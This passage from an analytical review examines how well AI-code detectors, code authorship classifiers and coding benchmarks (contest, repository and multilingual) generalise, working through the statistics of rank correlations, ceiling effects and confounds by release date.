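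Ispas and Nisioi's sixth-placed detector is also built on CodeBERT, so detectors based on this model range from about 0.27 to 0.737. They balanced the three languages during training, hid some of the text and numbers in the code, and split long snippets into pieces. They set the threshold partly on languages held out of training and partly on training snippets that a simpler classifier had misclassified. They didn't test these measures separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

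### What carries over, and whether it would survive in a repository

Comments may be the signal that transfers best to other code. Khamitov built a detector that reads only a snippet's comments. It scored 0.671 on the labelled sample and 0.638 on the full test set, whereas a CodeBERT detector that read the whole snippet scored 0.403 on the sample. AI models tend to write explanatory comments in a conversational tone in every language.

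Yotkova and colleagues used a decision tree only two levels deep with just two features: the share of lines that are comments and the share of words in the comments that are verbs. It scored 0.656. Skurla and colleagues' entry, built on a model with 27 billion parameters, scored only 0.04 higher.

Yotkova and colleagues reached their final score of 0.674 by adding rules that exploit leftovers from chatbot replies. One rule flags a snippet in which the name of a programming language stands alone on a line, which happens when a model formats its answer for display. About 5,000 of the training snippets contain such a line. This rule alone raised macro F1 by 0.05 compared with labelling every snippet as human-written. Another rule flags snippets in which more than 30 percent of the lines look like ordinary prose.

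These leftovers are unlikely to remain in production code. A stray "java" line stops a Java program from compiling, so a developer would delete it before adding the code to a project. Comments are more likely to remain, but a developer can remove or rewrite them in seconds. The test set therefore partly measures how well a detector recognises raw chatbot output, which threatens construct validity if the claim is about machine-written code in repositories.

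Comments can also cause a detector to misclassify code. Chauhan and Nur show a function written by GPT-4 that their system classified as human-written, apparently because its line-by-line comments resembled a tutorial. The same system flagged a person's two-line function, which had no comments, as AI-generated.

### Separating contest code from everything else that changed

The test set doesn't show that moving from contest code to production code caused the fall from 0.99 to 0.3 or 0.8, because the languages, the domains, the AI models that wrote the code, the length of the snippets and the share of machine-written code all changed at the same time.

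The test set also differs from the training set in format. In Chauhan and Nur's breakdown, 33.4 percent of the test snippets mix code and text in no identifiable language, a type that the training set lacks. All the Python and C++ snippets are algorithmic, and all the C#, PHP and Go snippets are research or production code. The organisers published no such details for the full test set, so the percentages are best treated as estimates. If the breakdown is roughly right, comparing a detector's results on Python and C# also means comparing contest code with research or production code.

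A crossed design would separate the two. The researcher trains a detector on contest code in some languages and then tests it on all four combinations of code type and language. With hypothetical macro F1 scores, the result might look like this:

| | Language in the training data | Language not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Contest code | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Production code | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A new language lowers the score by 0.08 when the code still comes from contests (top row), and production code lowers it by 0.28 when the language is familiar (left column). If the two losses simply added up, the last cell would be 0.98 − 0.08 − 0.28 = 0.62. It is 0.50, so combining the two changes lowers the score by a further 0.12, which statisticians call an interaction. A study with only the top-left and bottom-right cells would show a loss of 0.48, but not how much of it came from each change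 or from their interaction.

Khamitov says the organisers planned for these four settings, but the leaderboard score pools them. The labelled sample is too small to give a precise score for each setting. If its 1,000 snippets were spread evenly over the four settings, each would have about 56 machine-written snippets, and a recall of 70 percent would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

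A fair comparison also needs the same AI models, similar snippet lengths, the same formatting and the same share of machine-written code in all four cells. Macro F1 depends on that share even when a detector's error rates stay fixed. Each column also needs several languages, since a detector that works on C# may still fail on PHP.

Training and testing a detector on production code would show whether such code is hard to classify or just different from the contest code used to train the other detectors. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Khamitov reports that GPTSniffer, another detector based on CodeBERT, was over 95 percent accurate on Java code from GitHub, though its developers tested it only on Java and only against ChatGPT.

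Three larger datasets vary the same factors more deliberately. *CoDet-M4* (2025) covers several languages, AI models and domains, and Khamitov summarises its finding as a significant drop on both unseen languages and unseen domains. The same group then released Droid, which supplied the data for the SemEval task and has over a million snippets from 43 AI models in three domains and seven languages. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to two million snippets, 77 models and nine languages in *AICD Bench*. They conclude that detectors remain "far below practical usability", especially under distribution shift and on code that a person and a model wrote together. Language and domain therefore both seem to matter, but these results don't show how much each contributed to the loss in the SemEval task.

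Results for individual languages suggest that language accounts for the smaller part of the loss in accuracy. On labelled test snippets, Ispas and Nisioi's CodeBERT detector had an error rate of 14 percent for C++ and Java, which were in its training data, compared with 20 percent for JavaScript and 19 percent for C, which were not. If these snippets were the organisers' 1,000 and had the language mix that Chauhan and Nur estimate, about 130 were in JavaScript and 120 in Java. The six-point gap between those two languages would then have a standard error of nearly five points and could easily be due to chance.

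The 14 percent error rate is more informative. Khamitov's CodeBERT detector misclassified about 1 percent of the validation set. If Ispas and Nisioi's detector was similar, most of its extra errors appeared even in languages it was trained on. In that case, something else about the snippets, such as their domain, format or length, must have caused them.

Skurla and colleagues tested their detector on about 100,000 snippets from Droid, after removing any that had appeared in training or validation. C and C#, both new to the detector, were among its better languages, so an unfamiliar language need not mean a large drop in performance. The data are unbalanced across languages, though, so this doesn't show that C# is easy.

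### From Code Jam contestants to students

An authorship classifier chooses the writer of a program from a list of known candidates. In *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, Yemets and Horváth trained one, again based on CodeBERT, on Google Code Jam submissions and on coursework from a technical university. They had to train it separately on each dataset because the candidates were different people. Their study therefore tests whether a method stays accurate when retrained on other code, whereas the SemEval task tests whether an already trained detector does.

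They always tested the classifier on solutions to tasks for which its training data had no solution by the same author. The table gives the share of programs for which its top prediction was correct.

| Data | Candidates | Programs per author | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam, several rounds, most active contestants | 1,000 | Many | 70.7% | 0.10% |
| Code Jam 2022 | 636 | 10 | 27.9% | 0.16% |
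| Code Jam 2018 | 1,000 | 10 | 11.3% | 0.10% |
| Coursework, fixed assignments | 690 | 3.4 on average | 0.2% | 0.14% |
| Coursework, open projects | 812 | 3.1 on average | 0.06% | 0.12% |

In their abstract, Yemets and Horváth contrast the 70.7 percent with the two coursework results, but they acknowledge that part of this large gap comes from how much code the classifier had from each person. Among contestants, accuracy fell from 70.7 percent to between 11 and 28 percent when each had ten programs, and the students had about a third as many. They also point out that their Code Jam datasets come from different archives, so even the drop among contestants may have other causes.

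Training code may be even scarcer than the averages indicate. The dataset has only 2,487 submissions, so if the classifier gave one answer per submission, an accuracy of 0.06 percent must mean one correct answer among roughly 1,540 to 1,820. That would leave fewer than 950 programs for training, little more than one per student. Random guessing would have produced about two correct answers, so scoring "below chance" would have no special significance here.

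The classifier had so little student code to learn from that its near-zero score is weak evidence about whether students have recognisable styles. Researchers could test the effect of the amount of code by cutting the Code Jam data to three programs for each of 690 contestants and running the classifier again. If accuracy also fell to nearly zero, the amount of code would be enough to explain the students' result.

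A companion benchmark, which Yemets and Horváth use as supporting evidence, suggests that accuracy would not fall so far. With five solutions from each of 210 Code Jam contestants, the best model was right 53.5 percent of the time, and with 13 it was right 93.7 percent of the time. For students, going from five files to 15 raised accuracy only from 4.3 to 7.8 percent. The student and contestant groups may have differed in size, but a student with 15 files was still much harder to identify than a contestant with five.

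Yemets and Horváth also compared groups of equal size, using a simpler neural network that reads code character by character.

| Candidates | Code Jam 2021 | Coursework |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94.8% | 17.6% |
| 200 | 93.9% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 89.2% | 7.7% |

This comparison is better evidence of a real difference than the headline figures, although it matches the number of candidates but not the amount of code from each. It also makes the coursework result look less poor. Guessing among 100 students would be right 1 percent of the time, so 17.6 percent is well above chance, but it is far too low to support an accusation of cheating.

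Accuracy at identifying authors varied widely between courses at the same university. The best model reached 37.0 percent among 500 students in a Python course, but only 4.4 percent among 500 in a C course. In a Java course with just 97 students, it reached 1.7 percent, close to guessing. The courses differ in their assignments as well as their languages, so these figures don't show that Python code reveals more about its authors. They do show that coursework, like production code, is not a single target population.

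Yemets and Horváth suggest several reasons why students are harder to tell apart. Beginners have not yet settled into habits, assignments are short, and a whole class often starts from the same template. Some submissions may also have been written by a friend, in which case the label is wrong and a correct prediction would be counted as an error. The study doesn't separate these causes. When the models could decline to answer in low-confidence cases, their remaining answers were nearly perfect for contestants but still unreliable for the fixed assignments.

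### Authorship in real repositories

Coursework is a poor stand-in for production code. Professional developers are more experienced than students and have usually written far more code, which should make them easier to identify. But shared files may blur their individual styles, and automatic formatters erase the layout habits that many classifiers rely on. Accuracy on student code therefore can't be treated as an upper or lower limit on accuracy for professionals.

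Yemets and Horváth review two studies of conditions closer to production. In *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, Bogomolov and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on the usual datasets did much worse on more realistic data. They attribute the drop to "work context", the influence of a project and a team on how someone writes code. For example, if a developer always logs errors through one company's in-house library, a classifier may learn to recognise the developer by that library and then fail when the developer changes jobs. Code Jam contestants work alone, so contest data can't train a classifier to distinguish personal habits from a team's.

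Dauber and colleagues found that fragments of a few lines, which may be all one person contributes to a shared file, are much harder to attribute than whole programs. Accuracy became high again when they combined several fragments from the same account. This helps an investigator identify who is behind an account with a long history, but not trace a single suspicious change. For either use, a convincing evaluation would train on a developer's work in one project and test on the same person's work in another, which a contest corpus cannot provide.

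## Do contest scores predict performance on real software work?

Contest scores distinguish weak models from strong ones, but they poorly predict which of two strong models will do better in a real codebase. There is little direct evidence, and a high correlation between contest and repository scores can arise simply because newer models are better at nearly everything.

### Where contest performance stands

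The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, sets six problems worth 100 points each. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems, above the 361.12 required for a gold medal. The best human contestant, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026).

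The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it, but it took place before the problems became public and under the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. The system had far more computing power than the contestants, using up to 760 graphics processors. Five later runs of a simpler version averaged 521.72 points, and the lowest score, 495.0, was just below Xu's.

An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest finals (The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*). Another beat every human finalist in the algorithm division of the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, an event OpenAI sponsored, by solving all five problems (The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*).

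Developers also report Codeforces ratings, which rise or fall after each contest depending on how a contestant placed against the others. OpenAI's o3 model reached 2724 in early 2025, higher than 99.8 percent of competitors. These ratings are a poor measure of a system that beats everyone, because no opponent is strong enough to show how far ahead it is.

Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, point out that models' ratings also lack a standard protocol and vary with the prompt, the choice of contests and the number of attempts allowed. Two contest results for the same model can give opposite impressions. GPT-5 would have placed sixth among the human contestants at IOI 2025, according to OpenAI, but it solved only 5.9 percent of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark that olympiad medallists labelled.

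The IOI system also relied on repeated scoring by an official judge, which everyday programming rarely offers. It submitted ten programs at a time, used the judge's score for each group of tests to revise them, and did this for five rounds, making 50 attempts in total. On the IOI 2025 problems, the general version of the larger model scored 304 points with a single attempt and 502 with this procedure.

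### Where repository performance stands

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of changes to open-source projects. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and any other change scores the weighted total of the criteria it meets.

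| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Rank | FrontierCode 2.0 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 1 | 45.5% | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 2 | 42.8% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 4 | 28.6% | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 5 | 26.3% | 4 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 6 | 24.3% | 5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 3 | 23.9% | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 8 | 19.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 7 | 17.7% | 8 |

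In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score to 49.1 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is an average mark, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge. A blocked change scores zero and no change can score more than 100 percent, so if all tasks count equally, at least 49.1 percent of the attempts must have passed every blocking criterion. The share is higher if some of those changes lost marks elsewhere.

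AI systems have passed the best humans in programming contests, while the leading models still lose about half the marks on a demanding repository benchmark. The IOI system earned 89 percent of the available points, but that doesn't mean repository work is nearly twice as hard for AI as contest work, because the two scores come from different systems and the designers of each test chose its difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 lost nine points between versions of FrontierCode because Cognition had chosen larger tasks and stricter criteria.

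### Measuring whether two benchmarks agree

The usual way to compare two benchmarks is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. The researcher ranks the same n models on each benchmark, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means they are reversed, and 0 means neither predicts the other.

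*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 175 LiveCodeBench problems and on the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench, which require external libraries. The BigCodeBench tasks are closer to production code than contest problems, but the solution to each is still a single function. The table shows success rates calculated from the reported failures.

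| Model | LiveCodeBench | Rank | BigCodeBench-Hard | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 1 | 26.4% | 5 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 58.3% | 2 | 31.1% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.6% | 3 | 27.7% | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4% | 4 | 27.7% | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.9% | 5 | 31.8% | 1 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | 37.1% | 6 | 23.0% | 6 |

The squared differences add up to 32.5, so ρ = 1 − 195/210, or about 0.07. On these figures, the contest ranking is almost no help in predicting the library ranking.

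That conclusion depends heavily on one model, Llama. Without it, ρ rises to nearly 0.4. The BigCodeBench ranks are also unstable, because all six scores lie within nine points and each has a standard error of almost four. Some of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Sharifloo and colleagues found that many BigCodeBench prompts were ambiguous while the tests accepted only one interpretation, and that Llama often succeeded by reading the prompt literally.

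A correlation between a contest benchmark and a repository benchmark needs a realistic baseline, since even two closely related tests won't agree perfectly. The two versions of FrontierCode provide one, with a Spearman's ρ of 0.83 across the eight models in Cognition's table (the squared rank differences add up to 14). A contest benchmark with a ρ of 0.8 against FrontierCode 2.0 would therefore match its rankings about as closely as the previous version does.

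### Newer models improve at everything

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports Codeforces ratings for four models and the gains between them on SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark is a set of real GitHub issues whose tests have since proved faulty.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Gain in rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | | |
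| o1-preview | 1258 | 450 | 8.1 points |
| o1 | 1673 | 415 | 8.6 points |
| o3 | 2724 | 1,051 | 22.8 points |

The Pearson correlation between the ratings and the SWE-bench scores is 0.999, but this is not strong evidence that contest skill predicts repository skill, because the higher-scoring models are also newer. Any two abilities that OpenAI improved steadily over this period would correlate strongly, even if neither depended on the other.

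Suppose contest scores and repository scores each have a correlation of 0.9 with release date and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other will still be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The standard correction is the partial correlation, which removes the part that release date accounts for:

(r_cr − r_ct × r_rt) / √((1 − r_ct²)(1 − r_rt²)).

Here r_cr is the correlation between contest and repository scores, and r_ct and r_rt are their respective correlations with time. In this example, the numerator is 0.81 − 0.81, so the partial correlation is zero. Comparing only models released within a few months of one another also limits the effect of time, but leaves a smaller sample.

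In OpenAI's figures, each 100-point gain in Codeforces rating came with a gain of about two points on SWE-bench Verified (1.8, 2.1 and 2.2 over the three steps), and the largest gains on both came at the same step. This suggests that the same training improved both, but three steps within one company can't show that the rate would hold for other developers' models.

### Scores near the ceiling stop ranking models

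If two systems both solve 12 problems out of 12, their contest scores can't show which is better, and this weakens any correlation that includes them. The same problem is harder to notice when models' scores cluster just below perfect.

Suppose a group of models has an average success rate of 60 percent on a 175-problem benchmark, and their true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Chance adds an error of about √(0.6 × 0.4 / 175), or 3.7 points, to each score. Real differences between the models then make up 10² / (10² + 3.7²) = 88 percent of the variance in scores. Chance error multiplies a correlation by the square root of that share, so a true correlation of 0.80 with repository performance would appear as 0.75.

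Now suppose the models improve until they average 97 percent and their true abilities differ by only one point. The chance error falls to 1.3 points but is larger than the real differences, which make up just 38 percent of the variation. The same true correlation of 0.80 would appear as 0.49 because the benchmark had become too easy, even though the relation between the two abilities had not changed.

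### Training for contests can break the link

A contest score predicts performance on other work only if whatever raised the score also helps with that work. Ficek and colleagues show that specialised training can quickly raise only the score. They collected 22,000 contest problems, had a stronger model write 1.2 million worked solutions, and trained a small Nemotron model on them, then trained it further by rewarding programs that passed every test.

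With this training, the small model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro rose from 17.6 to 71.6 percent. A Nemotron model about 18 times as large scored 72.6 percent without it. On the IOI 2025 problems, the small model outscored the large one, with 48.5 percent of the points against 45.5 for a single attempt. Contamination is an unlikely explanation because the researchers removed the test problems from the training data.

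Judging general ability from these scores would make the two models look nearly equal. Ficek and colleagues tested them only on contests, so whether they are equally good at repository work is unknown. They caution that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of programming. Running the small model on a repository benchmark before and after the training would show how much of the 54-point gain transfers.

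OpenAI could also have tested this link with o1-ioi, a version of o1 trained further for the 2024 IOI. With its full contest strategy, o1-ioi reached a Codeforces rating of 2214, up from o1's 1673. But the comparison on SWE-bench Verified omits o1-ioi and includes only general-purpose models, for which contest scores and SWE-bench scores are most likely to be linked.

### ProxyWar: from passing tests to winning games

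In *ProxyWar*, Peng, Wang and Wu (2026) asked whether models that pass more tests also write programs that perform better in use. Eighteen models wrote Python programs to play nine games, including Sudoku, Connect Four and Texas Hold'em. Each program first faced unit tests, and the model could revise a failing program up to three times. The programs then competed in tournaments. Peng and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.23 between pass@1 and success in the tournaments, and conclude that traditional test scores miss much of what makes code effective.

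The study's pass@1 measures how well a model's first draft of a game-playing program did on unit tests. The correlation of 0.23 bears on whether code that passes its tests also performs well against rival programs. It does not show how well contest skill predicts software engineering performance, because the study included neither contest problems nor repository work.

Eighteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.23 runs from about −0.27 to 0.63, which covers everything from a weak inverse relation to a fairly strong positive one.

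The figure is also hard to reproduce. The rank correlation between the models' published pass@1 and overall win rates is about 0.45, or about 0.62 using average placing across the nine games instead of win rate. Peng and colleagues may have measured success in another way, but their discussion doesn't fully match the published results either. They describe o3-mini, which had the highest pass@1, as mid-tier in the tournaments, although its win rate of 38.8 percent was the second highest. The correlation is also sensitive to one unusual model, DeepSeek-R1, which won most often despite ranking fifteenth on pass@1. Without it, the correlation with win rate rises from 0.45 to 0.61.

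The study's design would weaken the correlation in any case. Twelve of the 18 models had a pass@1 between 91 and 98 percent, close to the ceiling. The models had also repaired their tournament programs, while pass@1 measures only first drafts, so a model that was good at fixing its own mistakes could do better in the games than expected from its pass@1.

The study does show that programs can pass the same tests and still differ in quality. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each got all of their programs into the tournaments, but DeepSeek-V3 won 35.9 percent of its matches and Claude won 21.0 percent. Each model played more than 10,000 matches with only 45 different programs, so the gap is less certain than one would expect from the number of matches.

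### Making programs faster

Optimisation is a useful case for comparison because speed can be measured the same way in a contest program and in a large system. The PIE dataset pairs slower and faster versions of contest submissions. A model is given the whole slow program and has to make it faster, and tests check that the output is still correct. In a repository, a programmer must usually first find the slow part, then speed it up without breaking anything that depends on it.

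A clever algorithm doesn't guarantee a fast program, either in contests or in real software work. In ProxyWar's Sudoku game, GPT-4.1 wrote a solver with two advanced search techniques, while DeepSeek-R1 used simple trial and error. GPT-4.1's program was nearly 28 times slower, because keeping track of the search took longer in Python than the techniques saved. An online judge would accept both programs if they finished within the time limit, so its verdict wouldn't show the difference in speed.

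The newest results from real repositories are strong. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark that Berkeley researchers released in December 2026. They took the code behind 48 computer science papers and deleted the part that implemented each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beat the original on the paper's own workloads. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks, two Gemini 4 models on 26 each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 24 and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

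The numerical difference between these results and the older speed-ups on contest programs is not meaningful, because the models, tasks and measures of success all differ. FrontierCS 2 does show that a strong agent can succeed inside a real repository if the goal is clear. Its tasks resemble contest problems in that the agent knows what to improve and a measurement determines whether it has succeeded.

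In a task of the same type from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another agent benchmark, the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt specifies which features to leave out, how the hidden tests will check correctness, and that the new code must be at least 5,000 times faster. Cognition contrasts this task with its own benchmark, where the agent has to work out some of the requirements.

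Repository benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. GPT-6 Astra is more than 16 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon on FrontierCode 2.0 but four tasks behind it on FrontierCS 2. A difference of four tasks out of 48 could be due to chance, but Astra clearly doesn't have a similarly large lead on FrontierCS 2.

### Passing tests and satisfying maintainers

Tests can show that a change works in the ways the test writer thought to check. A maintainer deciding whether to merge it must also consider whether colleagues can understand and extend it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents the first version of the FrontierCode benchmark as an attempt to measure this decision. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task. Version 1.1 combines hidden tests with a maintainer's criteria for correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and project conventions,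 according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Models score much lower on FrontierCode, which grades code on more than tests, than on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses only tests to check fixes to real GitHub projects. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro and 29.3 percent on FrontierCode. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2 and 13.4 percent.

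The two benchmarks use different tasks, and Cognition looked for difficult ones, so comparing their results doesn't show that maintainers reject most changes that pass their tests. To isolate the effect of the maintainers' standards, researchers would have to run the tests on a set of changes, have the maintainers review the same changes, and count how many passed the tests but were rejected.

The scores suggest that tests can understate the difference between two models. Fable 5 scored 11 points, or about a sixth, higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, but its FrontierCode score was more than double Opus 4.8's.

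Some of FrontierCode 2.0's criteria assess what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when similar code nearby has the same bug. Fixing only the reported case would pass a test written for that case, but the agent should also look for the other. Contest problems have no equivalent, because the statement defines the whole task and there is no existing code that could contain a second copy of the bug.

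FrontierCode's standard is probably stricter than everyday practice. In 80 percent of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, often because Cognition's audits found that the original change mishandled rare cases. One accepted change contained a security vulnerability. Some code that maintainers merged might therefore fail the benchmark, so a low score may understate how often they would accept a model's work.

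### What a contest score captures and what it leaves out

The best argument for contest scores is that hard problems test reasoning that programmers need everywhere. A contestant has to devise a method, keep track of many constraints and anticipate unusual inputs. OpenAI's researchers saw o3 write a slow but simple solution to some problems and use it to check the answers of its faster program. Checking this way would be just as valuable in a company's codebase, and it may help explain why o3 improved on SWE-bench Verified as well as on Codeforces.

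Contest failures are also relatively easy to interpret. Sharifloo and colleagues found that models failed more often on LiveCodeBench problems whose solutions were longer and had more branches. Single measures of complexity explained up to 32 percent of the variation in failure rates. They found no such clear relation in BigCodeBench-Hard, where unclear prompts and overly strict tests caused many failures. A low contest score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model struggles with complicated logic.

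A high contest score is less informative about real software work, because a contest problem removes much of what makes that work difficult. The model doesn't have to read a large codebase or work out what an unclear request means, and nobody has to maintain its program afterwards. Pan and colleagues write that higher Codeforces ratings rarely bring tangible benefits in real development, but they cite earlier work for this and do not measure it. Cognition, drawing on its experience with Devin, says that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unwritten constraints.

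One BigCodeBench task shows why inferring what users want is hard to test. The task was to write a program that goes through every address in a network. Claude Sonnet 4 failed because it skipped two addresses that Python programmers conventionally leave out, while Llama included them and passed. FrontierCode might well have rewarded Claude's approach, since its criteria often require an agent to follow conventions that aren't in the prompt. A well-written contest problem would have specified whether to include the two addresses, so it would not have tested the model's judgement.

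## What does a study of one programming language miss?

Two AI models can rank differently in Rust, Go or Ruby than they do in Python. On contest problems, Python scores predict most models' results in other languages well, but they are badly misleading for a few, and Python results alone don't show which ones.

### How the language can change a result

Training data most directly influences how a model's performance varies between languages. A model trained on much more Python than Rust may produce the right algorithm in both but implement it correctly only in Python.

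Languages also differ in when they detect mistakes. C++, Java and Rust compilers check a program before it runs and reject it if, for example, it passes text where a number belongs. In Python, the same mistake causes an error only when the program reaches the faulty line, so the program can still pass if no test runs that line. Rust's compiler also enforces strict rules about which part of a program may use each piece of memory. Python manages memory automatically, so Python tests don't show whether a model can follow such rules.

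When a judge sets a one-second time limit, the same algorithm can pass in C++ and fail in Python. An algorithm that takes about n log n steps needs some 20 million of them for an input of a million items. Python runs roughly 10 million simple steps per second, so it would take two seconds, whereas C++ would usually take less than a tenth of a second.

Some faults occur only in some languages. A standard C++ integer overflows above 2,147,483,647 and can produce a wrong answer, while Python integers grow as needed. Forgetting to release memory is a defect in C++ with no direct equivalent in ordinary Python code. Borg and colleagues' refactoring experiment used only Python, so it can't show how often AI introduces faults like these.

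### The same problems in twelve languages

*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) extends LiveCodeBench from Python to eleven more languages. Its main comparison uses problems from February to May 2025 (131 of them, judging by the reported percentages) and averages pass@1 over ten runs. It lists 24 entries for 22 models because two models appear twice with different amounts of reasoning. Every model was tested on the same problems in every language, so a gap between languages can't come from one language having harder problems.

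LiveCodeBench's AtCoder and Codeforces problems already ask for a program that reads input and prints an answer. LeetCode problems ask for a Python function, which the tests call directly. Ivanova and colleagues converted these tests to plain text, so the same tests work in all twelve languages. In one problem, the original function receives the list [3, 2, 2] and the number 2. In the converted version, the program reads "3 2 2" on one line and "2" on the next, then prints the answer, 3.

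| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Rust | Ruby | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium reasoning) | 71.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 70.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 74.0 | 75.8 | 73.9 | 56.7 | 47.7 | 49.4 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 55.0 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 63.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 11.5 | 2.8 | 18.3 | 22.7 |
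| Seed-Coder-8B | 22.1 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 21.6 | 23.0 |

Qwen leads GPT-OSS by 2.9 points in Python but trails by 22.8 in Rust and by 3.8 on average across the twelve languages. Each model is ahead in six of them. GPT-OSS's average lead comes mainly from Rust and Ruby, and without them it would shrink to about 0.2 points. The overall winner therefore depends on which languages the researchers included.

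A team choosing between the two models could weight each language by its share of the team's tasks. If a share r is in Rust and the rest in Python, Qwen's expected advantage is 2.9(1 − r) − 22.8r, which reaches zero at r = 2.9/25.7, or about 11 percent. With more Rust than that, GPT-OSS would be the better choice, provided the contest scores carried over to the team's work.

With 131 problems, each score has a standard error of about four points. A different set of problems could therefore put GPT-OSS ahead in Python too, but the 22.8-point gap in Rust is too large to explain that way.

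With five attempts per problem, Qwen solved 75.3 percent of the problems in Rust, which cut GPT-OSS's lead to 9.7 points. So Qwen could often write a correct Rust program, but not reliably. In Ruby, five attempts left the gap almost unchanged, at about 20 points.

### When Python is a fair proxy

For several models, testing in Python alone would have given nearly the same result as testing in all twelve languages. GPT-OSS-120B scored between 66.1 and 72.3 in ten of the twelve, and Seed-Coder's Python score was within a point of its average.

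Across all 24 entries, Spearman's ρ between the Python score and the average of the other eleven languages is about 0.71. Four entries account for most of the disagreement, and without them ρ rises to 0.98. Two of them are Nvidia's reasoning models, and the other two are distilled models, which were trained on the answers of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The 0.98 partly reflects the wide range of ability, with Python scores from 17 to 74, so it doesn't mean that Python scores can separate close rivals such as Qwen and GPT-OSS.

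OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, one of the Nvidia models, is the extreme case. It scored 64.4 in Python, only 1.9 points below DeepSeek-R1-0528, so the two would look nearly equal in a Python-only study. In Rust, it scored 2.8 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 63.1. Ivanova and colleagues attribute such gaps to a lack of training in multiple languages.

A comparison of Python and C++ supports that explanation. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on 232 problems from China's national olympiad and the International Collegiate Programming Contest.

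| Model | Pass@1, Python | Pass@1, C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 44.3% |
| o4-mini | 33.3% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| OlympicCoder-7B | 8.8% | 8.2% |

The last two models are the same size and learned from the same larger model. Their Python scores are almost identical, but OlympicCoder, which was trained on C++ solutions to contest problems, scored eight times as high as the other model in C++. The models may differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it is good evidence that training data can create a performance gap between languages.

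Ivanova and colleagues tested only openly available models. The OJBench results suggest that rankings of closed models can also change with the language, since Gemini 2.5 Pro leads o4-mini by 5.6 points in Python but trails it by 1.8 in C++. Both models are more than a year old, and the C++ difference is so small that it could be due to chance.

### When the test setup creates the gap

A low score in one language doesn't always mean the model writes that language badly. In Multi-LCB, wrong answers are the main cause of failure in almost every language, but C++, Java, Rust and Go also have many more compilation errors than Python. Crashes are more common in Java, C# and Go, where reading input takes more code. Part of the gap in scores between languages therefore comes from requiring programs to read plain text.

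One result looks like a technical fault. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 28.8 in TypeScript, which is essentially JavaScript with types, but only 6.3 in JavaScript. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 22.6 in JavaScript. The larger model can probably handle JavaScript at least as well, so its low score is more likely due to a quirk in how it formats its answers or reads input.

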